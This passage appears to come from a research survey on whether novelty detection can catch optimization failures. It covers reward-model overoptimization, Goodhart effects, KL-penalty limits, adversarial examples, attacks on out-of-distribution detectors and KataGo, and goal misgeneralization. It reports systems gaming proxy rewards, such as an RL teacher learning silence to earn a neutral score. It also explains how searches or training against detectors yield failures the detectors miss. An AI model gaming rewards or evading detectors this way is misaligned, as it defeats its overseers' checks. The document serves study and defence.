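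*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers that learned from demonstrations in three simulated tasks, each with a flawed proxy. In a pinball game, players could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. A one-legged robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward, and a car earned it for being far to the right. Ordinary optimizers exploited the proxy in all three tasks and got less true reward than the quantilizers. The strictest quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation of the demonstrations in the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

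Pinball was the only one of the three tasks where Carey's theory gave a guarantee. If the part of the reward that the proxy omits is never positive, and the demonstrations lose at most *k* to it on average, then a *q*-quantilizer loses at most *k*/*q*. The guarantee disappears when the proxy can also underrate actions without limit. Even the pinball result does not directly test the theorem, because Carey's quantilizers were trained only on samples from the base distribution and learned to imitate the best of them approximately.

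### Selecting noise and pushing to extremes

The failures so far came from a fixed set of outputs that the proxy overrated. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *regressional Goodhart*, as with the basketball team picked by height, the proxy's error contributes more than usual to the highest scores. In *extremal Goodhart*, optimization pushes outputs beyond the range where the proxy is reliable. *Embedded Agency* compares the two to interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate because behaviour may change sharply.

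For regressional Goodhart, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give an exact result for a simple case. Let the true reward *X* and the error *Z* be independent and follow bell curves, both centred on zero. An output with proxy score *s* then has an expected true reward of

*s* · Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*))

If the two variances are equal, an output with a score of 3 has an expected true reward of 1.5. That is half the score but still better than average, and a higher score always means a higher expected true reward. This kind of noise reduces the improvement below what the scores suggest, but it doesn't make the optimized system worse than the base policy.

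Thicker-tailed errors are more harmful. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, true quality could still follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, while the error exceeds any value *t* above 1 with probability 1/*t*². An output with a proxy score of 10 would then have an expected quality about 0.3 above average, and one with a score of 100 only about 0.03 above. A score that high almost certainly comes from an enormous error, so it carries hardly any information about quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, the proxy and the goal can even be negatively correlated among the top scores.

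Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result for selection by threshold. When the error is independent of true quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, the expected quality of outputs above the threshold falls back to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead rises without limit. Both results concern outputs the base policy could have produced, so staying within its support doesn't protect a developer from heavy-tailed error.

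Even extremal Goodhart can get past a novelty detector. Gao and colleagues give the example of a scoring model that learned to reward long answers because longer answers were always better in its training data. Past some length, this stops being true. A detector that compares topics and vocabulary would miss these overlong answers, although one that measures length would flag them.

### What happened to true reward under optimization

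Gao and colleagues also measured the combined effect. Human judgments are expensive, so they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. They used its verdicts to train smaller proxy models, between 3 million and 3 billion parameters in size, and then optimized a language model against the proxies. The large model's score, standing in for true reward, first rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed

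*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* is the square root of the divergence and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this α is not the detector's flag rate). True reward peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back at its starting level at *d* = α/β, which corresponds to four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from runs with up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 drafts, at about 10 nats. Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the decline. A larger language model did better overall but exploited the proxy to about the same extent.

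Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in the α term to regressional Goodhart and expect extremal Goodhart to explain most of the β term, which produces the decline in true reward. Well-behaved noise alone can't explain the decline, because true reward would then keep rising with the proxy. Heavy-tailed noise could also explain it, but when Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, the scores of ordinary chatbot text looked roughly like a bell curve. That makes heavy-tailed errors less likely in such models, though Gao and colleagues used different ones.

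If extremal Goodhart is the explanation, the selected outputs are "out of distribution" only in a weak sense. Even with 60,000 drafts, the unoptimized language model wrote every selected text. The proxies were trained on at most 90,000 comparisons spread over many prompts, so for any given prompt the training data probably included few or no outputs as extreme as the top one in 60,000. Such an output is within the support of the training distribution but absent from the training sample.

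One remedy is to collect judgments of new outputs during optimization and retrain the proxy on them. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this more often raises the final true reward in reinforcement learning but leaves the regressional loss unchanged.

### Reinforcement learning has no such cap

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Each update starts from the previous version and makes rewarded behaviour a little likelier, so the increases compound. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same true reward. There is no fixed limit on how much likelier an output can become, so something the base policy would write once in 10⁴⁰ attempts can end up as the normal response. Such outputs may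 or may not look strange, as the exploits of real language models show.

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the divergence from the base policy, where β now sets the penalty's strength. As Beirami and colleagues recount, the ideal solution multiplies each output's base probability by *e*^(*r*/β), where *r* is its reward, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the density ratio can't exceed about 22,000. At β = 0.02 the cap is about 5 × 10²¹, and if rewards are unbounded there is no cap. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty did not measurably improve the true reward reached at a given divergence. It acted much like stopping training early, though they caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

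A finite divergence guarantees that anything impossible under the base policy stays impossible. But a language model normally assigns some probability, however tiny, to every sequence of tokens, so the guarantee rules out very little.

#### Large errors at low divergence

Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed errors a policy can keep its divergence close to zero and still reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward. In the earlier example, where the error exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*², one base-policy output in 100 million has an error above 10,000. If a new policy produces such outputs one time in 1,000 and otherwise behaves as before, its average proxy reward rises by at least about 10, while the divergence is only about 0.01 nats. True quality hardly changes, since 999 outputs in 1,000 come from the same distribution as before. A policy can get the same gain with even less divergence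 by producing larger errors less often.

A batch test is slow to detect such a policy. At 0.01 nats per output, an observer needs roughly 1,700 outputs to collect as much evidence as it would get from ten outputs that a scoring program had each chosen as the best of 16 drafts. Checking outputs individually may work better, because the rare outputs with enormous errors might well look unusual.

When errors are light-tailed, a small divergence permits only a small gain in proxy reward. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the divergence penalty lets true quality grow without limit under the optimal policy. Kwa and colleagues think independence probably doesn't hold in practice. They also note that many other kinds of policy score well, so training may not find the harmful low-divergence ones. A bounded reward, they add, prevents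 the problem.

To look for extreme errors that random sampling would miss, the researchers also used a search algorithm to find token sequences that one of the reward models scored highly. The best sequence was very improbable under a Llama chat model. Using it 1 percent of the time would barely raise average reward (by less than 0.03) but would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model. The sequence's negative log-probability is about 10 nats per token, a perplexity above 20,000. In this case, then, the search did leave the range of familiar text, and a likelihood-based detector would flag the result immediately.

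#### Imitators that can't rule things out

Developers would like the optimized model to stay close to people they trust, but the base policy is usually only a model that predicts those people, and developers can measure divergence only from that model. Cohen and colleagues show that the two distances can be very different. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor has to leave some probability for actions the people would never take, because it hasn't seen enough to exclude them. An optimizer can then raise that probability while staying close to the predictor.

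Cohen and colleagues' proof uses an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. Any hypothesis about how people act has a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that they will pursue reward. Both fit all the data equally well, and the variant is longer only by the code needed to describe the event and the pursuit of reward. If that code takes 30 bits, the predictor must give the variant at least about a billionth of the original's weight, so the optimizer can switch to the variant while diverging from the predictor by only about 21 nats. This divergence doesn't depend on how safely the people behaved, and more training data increases it only by making the simplest unprecedented event more complicated. The proof shows that this increase is extraordinarily slow.

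Because real language models are not ideal predictors, "RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do" also reports an experiment in which Mixtral played both teacher and student in a 256-token conversation. Reinforcement learning trained the teacher to draw replies with positive sentiment from the student, with a hard limit on the total divergence from the original model. The teacher learned to say nothing, because silence tends to produce an empty reply, which the sentiment model rates as neutral, and the teacher could repeatedly earn the neutral reward of 0.5. It did this reliably with a limit of 20 nats and with moderate success at 10 nats.

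Most of the divergence came in the first few empty turns. After that, the original model also predicted more silence, because the transcript already contained several empty turns. Averaged over the conversation, 10 nats is about 0.04 nats per token, so a detector that averages surprise over a whole text could easily miss the change. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind has a teacher who keeps saying nothing, yet a divergence of 10 nats was enough to produce this behaviour. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the original model's transcripts better in 85 percent of comparisons with the 10-nat teacher and 89 percent with the 20-nat teacher.

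The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't test whether the most rewarding strategies are generally simple, and the failure was unpleasant rather than catastrophic.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem also gives some support to novelty detection, because the dangerous switch happens after an unprecedented event. They propose an alternative similar in spirit to Plaut's, in which an imitator considers all the hypotheses that remain reasonably plausible, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, and asks a person for help with whatever probability is left over. With high probability, a system that stays close to this cautious imitator stays at least as close to the trusted people. But nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator.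 A detector that flagged every unprecedented event would also raise alarms often because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, self-driving cars keep meeting new road conditions even after training on enormous datasets.

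## Confident errors on ordinary inputs

Selection can make a failure common only if the model already fails on some inputs. Even very accurate models often do, sometimes with high confidence. Training improves average performance, so very rare kinds of input have little influence on what the model learns. Random tests rarely include such inputs, but a search can find them by repeatedly changing an input in ways that make the model do worse.

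### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this with a problem simple enough to analyse exactly, often called "adversarial spheres". Two spheres in 500-dimensional space have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. Each input is a random point on one of them, and the model has to identify which. The points are spread evenly over each sphere, so all points on the same sphere are equally typical. A detector that flags low-density inputs therefore can't separate the model's errors on a sphere from its correct answers there, even if its density estimates are exact.

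Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere. The network made no errors on these 20 million test points, so its error rate is probably below about 1 in 7 million, though not necessarily zero.

The researchers then searched for errors. They started from a random point, moved it a little in the direction that most increased the network's loss (the penalty for wrong answers used in training), and rescaled it to its original distance from the centre. They repeated this up to 1,000 times. The rescaling kept every point on the original sphere, so the correct answer never changed. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018), a follow-up study, notes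 that the network is confident in these wrong answers and suggests local overfitting as the cause.

#### Mistakes that usually cancel

A simpler network shows how this can happen. After a rotation of the coordinates, it computes

Σ αᵢ *z*ᵢ²

and answers "outer sphere" if the sum exceeds 1. Here *z*ᵢ is the point's position along direction *i*, and the 500 coefficients αᵢ come from training. The squares add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer, so the network is right everywhere only if every coefficient is between 1/1.69, about 0.59, and 1.

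Suppose that half of the coefficients are 0.5 and half are 1.1, so all of them are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere spreads its squared length over all 500 directions, so its sum will be close to the average coefficient, 0.8. The standard deviation is only about 0.02, so a sum above 1 would be about ten standard deviations from the average, and the network will practically never fail a random test. But a point that lies entirely along one of the directions with a coefficient of 1.1 has a sum of 1.1, and the network wrongly places it on the outer sphere.

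Gilmer and colleagues found this pattern in a network trained on a million points. It made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, although well over half of its coefficients were outside the correct range. A network of the same design learned a perfect solution when it was trained on fresh points at every step. They also started a network with every coefficient correct and trained it on a limited sample. Its average loss fell but its worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps a search could find errors.

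Lying along a single direction does not make a failing point detectable, because every point on the sphere lies along its own direction and the sphere looks the same from all directions. Only someone who already knows which directions the network gets wrong could pick out the failing points.

#### Error rate and distance

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit on how far away the errors can be. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in *n* dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

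Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √*n*

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a bell curve exceeds with probability μ. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 percent gives a distance of about 0.10. An error rate of one in a million gives about 0.21, so making errors 10,000 times rarer only doubles the distance.

The proof relies on an old theorem that, on a sphere, a cap around one pole is the shape that keeps a set of errors as far as possible from everything else. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface is close to the equator, whichever pole one picks, so a cap that covers even 1 percent of the surface must extend almost to the equator. In 500 dimensions, a random point's height above the equator has a standard deviation of about 0.045, and the 1 percent cap begins at a height of about 0.10. Most points are therefore a short distance from the cap, and they would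 be even closer to errors arranged in any other shape.

The limit holds for every model, however it was trained. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the distances they measured were close to the limit wherever the error rate was high enough to measure. They conclude that, on the spheres, errors found by a search have no distinguishing feature that a defender could look for.

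### Whether the geometry carries over

The theorem assumes that the data have many dimensions and vary equally in every direction. The problem seems to arise only when there are many dimensions, since the search found no errors with fewer than 100, though it may have missed some. Photographs and handwriting have many dimensions, but they vary far more in some directions than in others.

Gilmer and colleagues checked this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 percent of the data and was an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. A real network with an error rate of 0.7 percent had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so geometry alone doesn't force errors on MNIST to be that close. The researchers also note that adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to fool it) had made networks harder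 to fool without reducing their ordinary error rate.

The errors are not inevitable even on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that uses a modest amount of data to produce a classifier that is near-perfect even against a search for errors. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that a model which captures the relevant symmetries of the data can have such errors only in regions of low density. On the spheres, the symmetry is that rotating a point never changes the right answer. The second paper's result is encouraging for novelty detection, but it concerns an idealised model whose designers know the symmetries in advance, and nobody has a list of them for, say, good computer code.

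The spheres example shows that a model can pass 20 million random tests and still be confidently wrong on points exactly as typical as the ones it passed. It doesn't show how often realistic models' errors are of this kind, which has to be measured on realistic data.

### Errors that do leave familiar territory

The best defense of novelty detection is that an unconstrained search usually finds errors on inputs that a good enough detector would flag. An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a model fail. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial images stay on the *data manifold*, the small part of the space of all possible pixel grids that realistic images occupy.

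One of their data sets contained the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, which a program had shifted, stretched, slanted and rotated. Because the researchers knew exactly how the program made the images, they knew the manifold exactly. They altered test images to fool a classifier, without requiring the result to look like a letter in any font. The closest real letter to each altered image was almost always the image they had started from. The search had moved almost straight off the manifold, adding what looks like random noise. The same happened with EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, although there the researchers had to approximate the manifold.

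Stutz and colleagues then restricted the search to the manifold. They stopped altering pixels and altered the settings of a program that generates characters, such as a letter's rotation or the details of its strokes. The search still found errors, but with much more difficulty. The misclassified characters looked like ordinary variations, such as an 8 without its tail. More training data made these errors rarer, in step with the classifier's ordinary test error, but did little to stop attacks that left the manifold. Stutz and colleagues conclude that errors on the manifold are ordinary mistakes that a search happens to find.

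Their measurements are the main evidence for the reply. On EMNIST, the free search produced images that were clearly farther from the manifold than the restricted search's, so a detector that measured this distance could presumably flag many of them. But the experiments used simple images and didn't measure a detector's recall. The nonsensical token sequence that a search found for a reward model is a similar case in text. The reply is weaker where an optimizer can't add noise. For example, a game-playing agent can only make legal moves, and a language model under a tight divergence penalty can only write fairly probable text.

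Researchers also disagree about whether the noisy images count as unfamiliar. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* that a stop sign with invisible noise is still a stop sign and should count as coming from the same distribution as other stop signs. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since under Stutz and colleagues' stricter definition the noise takes the image off the manifold.

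#### Searching against the detector

A detector is also a model, and a search can find its errors. Chen and colleagues made several standard detectors accept novel images and reject familiar ones by changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range.

*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested detectors without unnatural noise. The familiar images were CIFAR-10 pictures, and the novel ones were photographs of house numbers. At least seven detectors separate these two collections almost perfectly. Yoon and colleagues trained an image generator on the house numbers, then searched its output for the pictures that each detector scored as most familiar. The AUROC of a detector based on Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.993 to 0.169, far worse than chance. The best detector, which combines several scores, fell only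 from 0.998 to 0.893. But when the novel images were faces, the same detector fell from 0.890 to 0.484.

Both studies searched for failures that the detector would miss. An optimizer that maximises only a proxy reward gains nothing by avoiding flags, so its failures should be easier to catch than these. But if developers penalise flagged behaviour in training, or discard flagged outputs and keep the best of the rest, they select for failures that look familiar to the detector.

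### People who hunt for errors

People can search for confident errors too, and they have the advantage of knowing what an ordinary input is. In *Beat the Machine* (2015), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost made a game of asking people to submit cases that a model would get wrong, such as web pages that a content filter would misjudge. They paid people in proportion to the size of the model's error, so a confident mistake earned more than a borderline one.

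The payment rule addresses a gap in normal quality control. Reviewers with limited time often check the cases a model is least sure about. If a filter is 99 percent sure that a hateful page is harmless, the page never reaches them. Attenberg and colleagues call such cases "unknown unknowns", because the model is confident and its operators have no sign that anything is wrong. The players found more errors than standard testing did, and many more on which the model was confident. These cases seemed to belong to coherent groups of inputs that the model had missed completely, rather than being isolated.

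Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, made the search more systematic. Their method groups the inputs that a model answers confidently by their features and the model's confidence. A person then checks inputs from different groups, and the method returns more often to groups where the person has found errors while still trying others. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it does need confident errors to cluster, because if they are scattered at random, finding one doesn't help find the next.

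In their leading example, the training pictures show black dogs and white or brown cats, and the model confidently labels a white dog as a cat. This is a less clear example than the spheres because the training data were biased, with no white dogs. Whether a white dog counts as novel depends on the representation, since both white fur and dogs were common in training.

Neither approach requires the failures to look unfamiliar, but both require a person who can recognise a wrong answer. This is easy with a picture of a dog, but it was harder for the people who judged the simulated claw because the failure looked like success.

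### When the agent can't see the difference

Some blind spots come from gaps in a system's input. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn in a simulator and then act in a world where a feature missing from their input matters. A car trained without emergency vehicles, for example, may have an input for "vehicle approaching from behind" but none for a siren. It has learned to stay in its lane when a delivery van approaches, so it wrongly does the same for an ambulance.

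If φ(*s*) is the agent's description of the true situation *s*, the two cases satisfy

φ(van) = φ(ambulance)

A detector that sees only the description φ(*s*) of a situation *s* has to give the same score to all situations with the same description. Suppose 10,000 vehicles approach from behind, 20 of them ambulances, and all have the same description. The detector can flag all 10,000 or none, and it will normally flag none because the description is common. A better distance measure or a larger reference set can't help, because the description leaves out the information that distinguishes ambulances from other vehicles. Tampering with a sensor can have the same effect if it makes a bad situation produce a normal reading.

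Ramakrishnan and colleagues used feedback from an observer who could see the missing feature and who either demonstrated the right behaviour or corrected the agent's actions. Blind spots are rare, and the feedback is noisy because the same description sometimes comes with a correction and sometimes does not. The researchers therefore combined the feedback on each description to estimate whether it concealed a blind spot, and trained a second model to predict blind spots in situations the observer had not covered. This method predicted blind spots better than the baselines did in two simple test environments. The agent could then ask for help only in the kinds of situation where somebody had seen it go wrong, though it would still have to ask about many delivery vans.

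### Beating superhuman Go programs

The most striking confident errors in a highly capable system come from the board game Go, but whether they occur on ordinary inputs is open to dispute. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human, learned mostly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations.

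Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into ending the game early, and a simple rule blocked this. The second, trained with about 14 percent as much computing power as KataGo, won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against a version much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, which can take over an hour, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games.

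The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large group of stones that loops back on itself, then surrounding and capturing the loop. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would practically never lose.

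#### How unusual the positions are

The attacker makes only legal moves, so it can't add anything like pixel noise. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says that looped groups probably do appear in the training games, but very rarely. He says the network learned rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups and extrapolated them wrongly to loops. The positions are therefore probably inside the support of the training distribution, but rare enough that one could reasonably call them novel. Players had already noticed related weaknesses. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, an earlier post about KataGo's training, lists large-scale fights and particular unusual shapes as known blind spots of otherwise superhuman programs.

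Suppose that large loops appear in one self-play game in 1,000. A detector with a feature for "this group forms a large loop" could flag every one of them with very few false alarms. But designers would think of that feature only after somebody had found the exploit. A dangerous position can have almost the same arrangement of stones as a harmless one. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which broke the loop in one of them. KataGo's activations were fairly similar up to the 25th layer but differed strongly in a few channels of the 26th. A detector that averaged over all the activations might miss such a local difference.

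The attacker's weak play is another possible clue. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with games from this research, describes a game in which KataGo's estimated chance of winning reached 98 percent by move 24. An estimate that high so early should be unusual in self-play, so a detector that compared win estimates with those from self-play might flag the game early. However, it would also flag games against beginners, and the website notes little else that was suspicious at that stage.

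The Go results are therefore weaker evidence than the spheres for errors on *typical* inputs, but stronger evidence that a capable system's confidence doesn't indicate when it is wrong, and that a rare blind spot can remain after an enormous amount of training.

#### Attempts to close the blind spot

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The program soon beat the original attacker almost every time. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different loop to win 47 percent of 400 games against a defended version of KataGo.

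In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developers' own, which by then used more positions. A newly trained attacker won 56 percent of games against a version of KataGo from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker won 91 percent of games against a version from December 2023, at a much lower search setting. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, a trick that involved no loop.

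For nine rounds, the second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final program lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against, but it lost 42 percent at the high search setting to the last attacker, which it had not trained against. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the program's computing power, won 81 percent of games at a low search setting and only 4 percent at a moderately high one, so the defence made attacks harder.

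For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a transformer. If local processing had caused the weakness, this change should have removed it. The new program reached the level of top human players but lost 78 percent of games to a version of the loop attack. Tseng and colleagues suspect that learning from self-play causes the weakness, because a program that is trained only against copies of itself gains little from exploring such positions.

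Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all of them, because loops, liberties and neighbouring groups can combine in too many ways. Top players apparently still think they can exploit the weakness. In August 2026 the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can beat the strongest programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), though this is a player's remark rather than a controlled test.

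The defences also make loops more familiar, much as the coding agent's late training runs made its disabled tests look normal. In the nine-round experiment, 18 percent of the training games were against an attacker that used loops. A detector that used those games as its reference set would no longer flag a loop as unusual, even though some loops still defeated the program.

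## New combinations of familiar features and misgeneralized goals

In Go, as in any setting where inputs have many parts, there are too many combinations to cover in training. A detector that looks for unfamiliar parts will not flag a new combination if each part is common in the training data.

### Counting combinations

Suppose 50 yes-or-no features describe each input to a driving system, such as whether the road is wet or whether a cyclist is visible. There are 1,225 pairs of features, each with four possible settings, for a total of 4,900. Groups of three features have 156,800 possible settings, and groups of five have about 68 million. All 50 features together have 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion.

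Rick Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed a measure called *combinatorial coverage*, mainly for testing software. A *t*-way setting is a choice of values for *t* particular features, and the *t*-way coverage of a set of examples is the share of all such settings that appear in at least one example. With three binary features, the examples 000, 011, 101 and 110 cover all 12 pair settings but only four of the eight triple settings. The input 111 is a new triple, though every pair in it is familiar.

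Any realistic training set is missing some combinations of feature values. If independent coin flips set all 50 features in each of 10,000 examples, the examples almost certainly include every possible combination of values for any five features. But a new input generated the same way contains about 10 billion ten-feature combinations, and on average about 590,000 of them appear in none of the examples. A detector that flagged every new combination would therefore flag nearly every input.

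So the designer has to decide how many features a new combination can have and still count. Kuhn's studies of software failures give some reason to hope that a small number would be enough, because one or two settings triggered most of the failures and none needed more than about six. Neural networks may fail differently, though, since they have no explicit conditions for a programmer to get wrong.

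Coin flips are also an unusually easy case. Real features are correlated, so even a very large data set can lack some pairs. With 95 percent pair coverage, 245 of the 4,900 settings would be missing. Most of them might be harmless, but a detector that only counts pairs can't separate those from the harmful ones.

### Damaged parts and wrong arrangements

Factory inspection allows a direct comparison between unfamiliar parts and unfamiliar arrangements. In 2022, Paul Bergmann and colleagues at the company MVTec published MVTec LOCO, a set of photographs for testing defect detectors trained only on pictures of good products. Some of the faulty products have dents, scratches or dirt. Others have intact parts in the wrong arrangement, such as a compartment with two pushpins instead of one, or a juice bottle whose label shows the wrong fruit.

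One established method, which examines small patches of a picture, had an AUROC of about 0.88 for detecting damage but only about 0.66 for detecting wrong arrangements. The team's method, which added a network that takes in the whole picture, scored about 0.81 for damage and about 0.86 for wrong arrangements.

Wrong arrangements are therefore detectable, at least when the designers know that arrangement matters and good products all look alike. Neither condition holds for a system that acts in a varied world, where most new arrangements are harmless and nobody has specified for the detector which relations between the parts matter.

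### When coin and wall come apart

Goal misgeneralization can result when two features that always appeared together in training later appear separately. In CoinRun, these features were the coin and the right-hand wall. Langosco and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the level, and no other reward, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward throughout training.

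With suitable features, the novelty in the altered levels is very simple to describe. "Coin here" and "no wall beside it" are each familiar, and only the combination is new. A detector that had these two features and counted how often they occurred together would flag every coin in open ground, but it is difficult to build a detector that has them.

Rohin Shah and colleagues, from whom Langosco and colleagues took the term "goal misgeneralization", describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it and lost reward. The spheres and the partner were familiar, but following the partner no longer meant visiting the spheres in the right order.

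Langosco and colleagues suggest two conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for such failures. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new situations, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but not afterwards. Both conditions are easy to meet. The CoinRun agent trained on many different automatically generated levels, which taught it to avoid monsters and pits wherever they were, but none of the levels placed the coin away from the wall.

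A success rate can hide a misgeneralized goal. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. A crude program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50 percent. The agent mostly picked up coins that happened to be in its way. In one level it kept jumping against the far wall with the coin visible behind it.

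Their company, Aligned AI, has a proprietary method that first let an agent explore 50 altered levels without reward, then produced two guesses at the intended goal, the coin and the right-hand end. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.42 percent of levels. When a person chose the right guess by comparing two pictures, the figure rose to 71.70 percent. That single choice was quite valuable, but the person could make it only after the method had found the ambiguity.

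### How much variety is enough

The most direct remedy is to separate the features in training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with different shares of randomly placed coins. A share of just 2 percent greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. The remedy worked less readily in a maze game, where the reward in training was a piece of cheese near the upper right corner. The researchers gradually enlarged the area in which the cheese could appear, but the agent kept using the corner as a guide until that area was quite large, long after the corner had stopped being a perfect guide.

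Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a little variety may not be enough. They call a level *distinguishing* if pursuing the proxy goal there can sacrifice the true one. Suppose that such levels make up a share α of training, that the best behaviour for the proxy is also best for the true goal on all other levels, and that total reward per level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so

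average loss in training ≤ α

Real training stops at an agent that is nearly optimal, say within ε of the best possible average. If α is no larger than ε, that agent can have the wrong goal. Suppose the distinguishing levels make up a share β of deployment, and pursuing the proxy can lose more than *C* on each of them. Then some agent good enough for training to stop at loses more than β*C* on average in deployment. With α at 0.5 percent, β at 90 percent and *C* at 0.8, the loss is at most 0.005 in training and more than 0.72 in deployment. The theorem shows only that such an agent can exist. Whether training produces it depends on which goal is easier to learn.

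They then trained agents in three grid-world games and varied α from 0 to 10 percent. For comparison, they trained some agents only on distinguishing levels. In one game, ordinary training produced agents with the intended goal once about 1 percent of the levels were distinguishing. In the other two, ordinarily trained agents misgeneralized until the share was around 10 percent.

These last failures matter for novelty detection because they occur on levels that the training distribution contains. The test levels came from the same generator as the distinguishing levels in training, so a detector flags the same share of both. Suppose distinguishing levels make up 3 percent of the training data (α = 3 percent) and the detector flags 1 percent of all training levels. Even if every level it flagged in training were a distinguishing one, it would catch only a third of the distinguishing levels,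 in training or in deployment. In general, the detector's recall on distinguishing levels can't exceed the share of all training levels it flags (its false positive rate) divided by α. Adding a few more distinguishing levels to the training data can therefore make the failure harder to detect without fixing it.

#### Searching for the levels that matter

As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by *regret*, the difference between the reward an agent gets on a level and the most it could have got. An adversary looks for levels where regret is high while the agent trains to reduce it. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can raise regret by moving the cheese away from the corner, and it keeps doing so until the agent learns to go to the cheese. They prove that an agent within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of optimal on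 any mixture of the available levels.

Here an optimizer searches for failures before deployment without having to measure novelty. But the theorem assumes an ideal adversary, a correct reward on the distinguishing levels, and a way to generate those levels.

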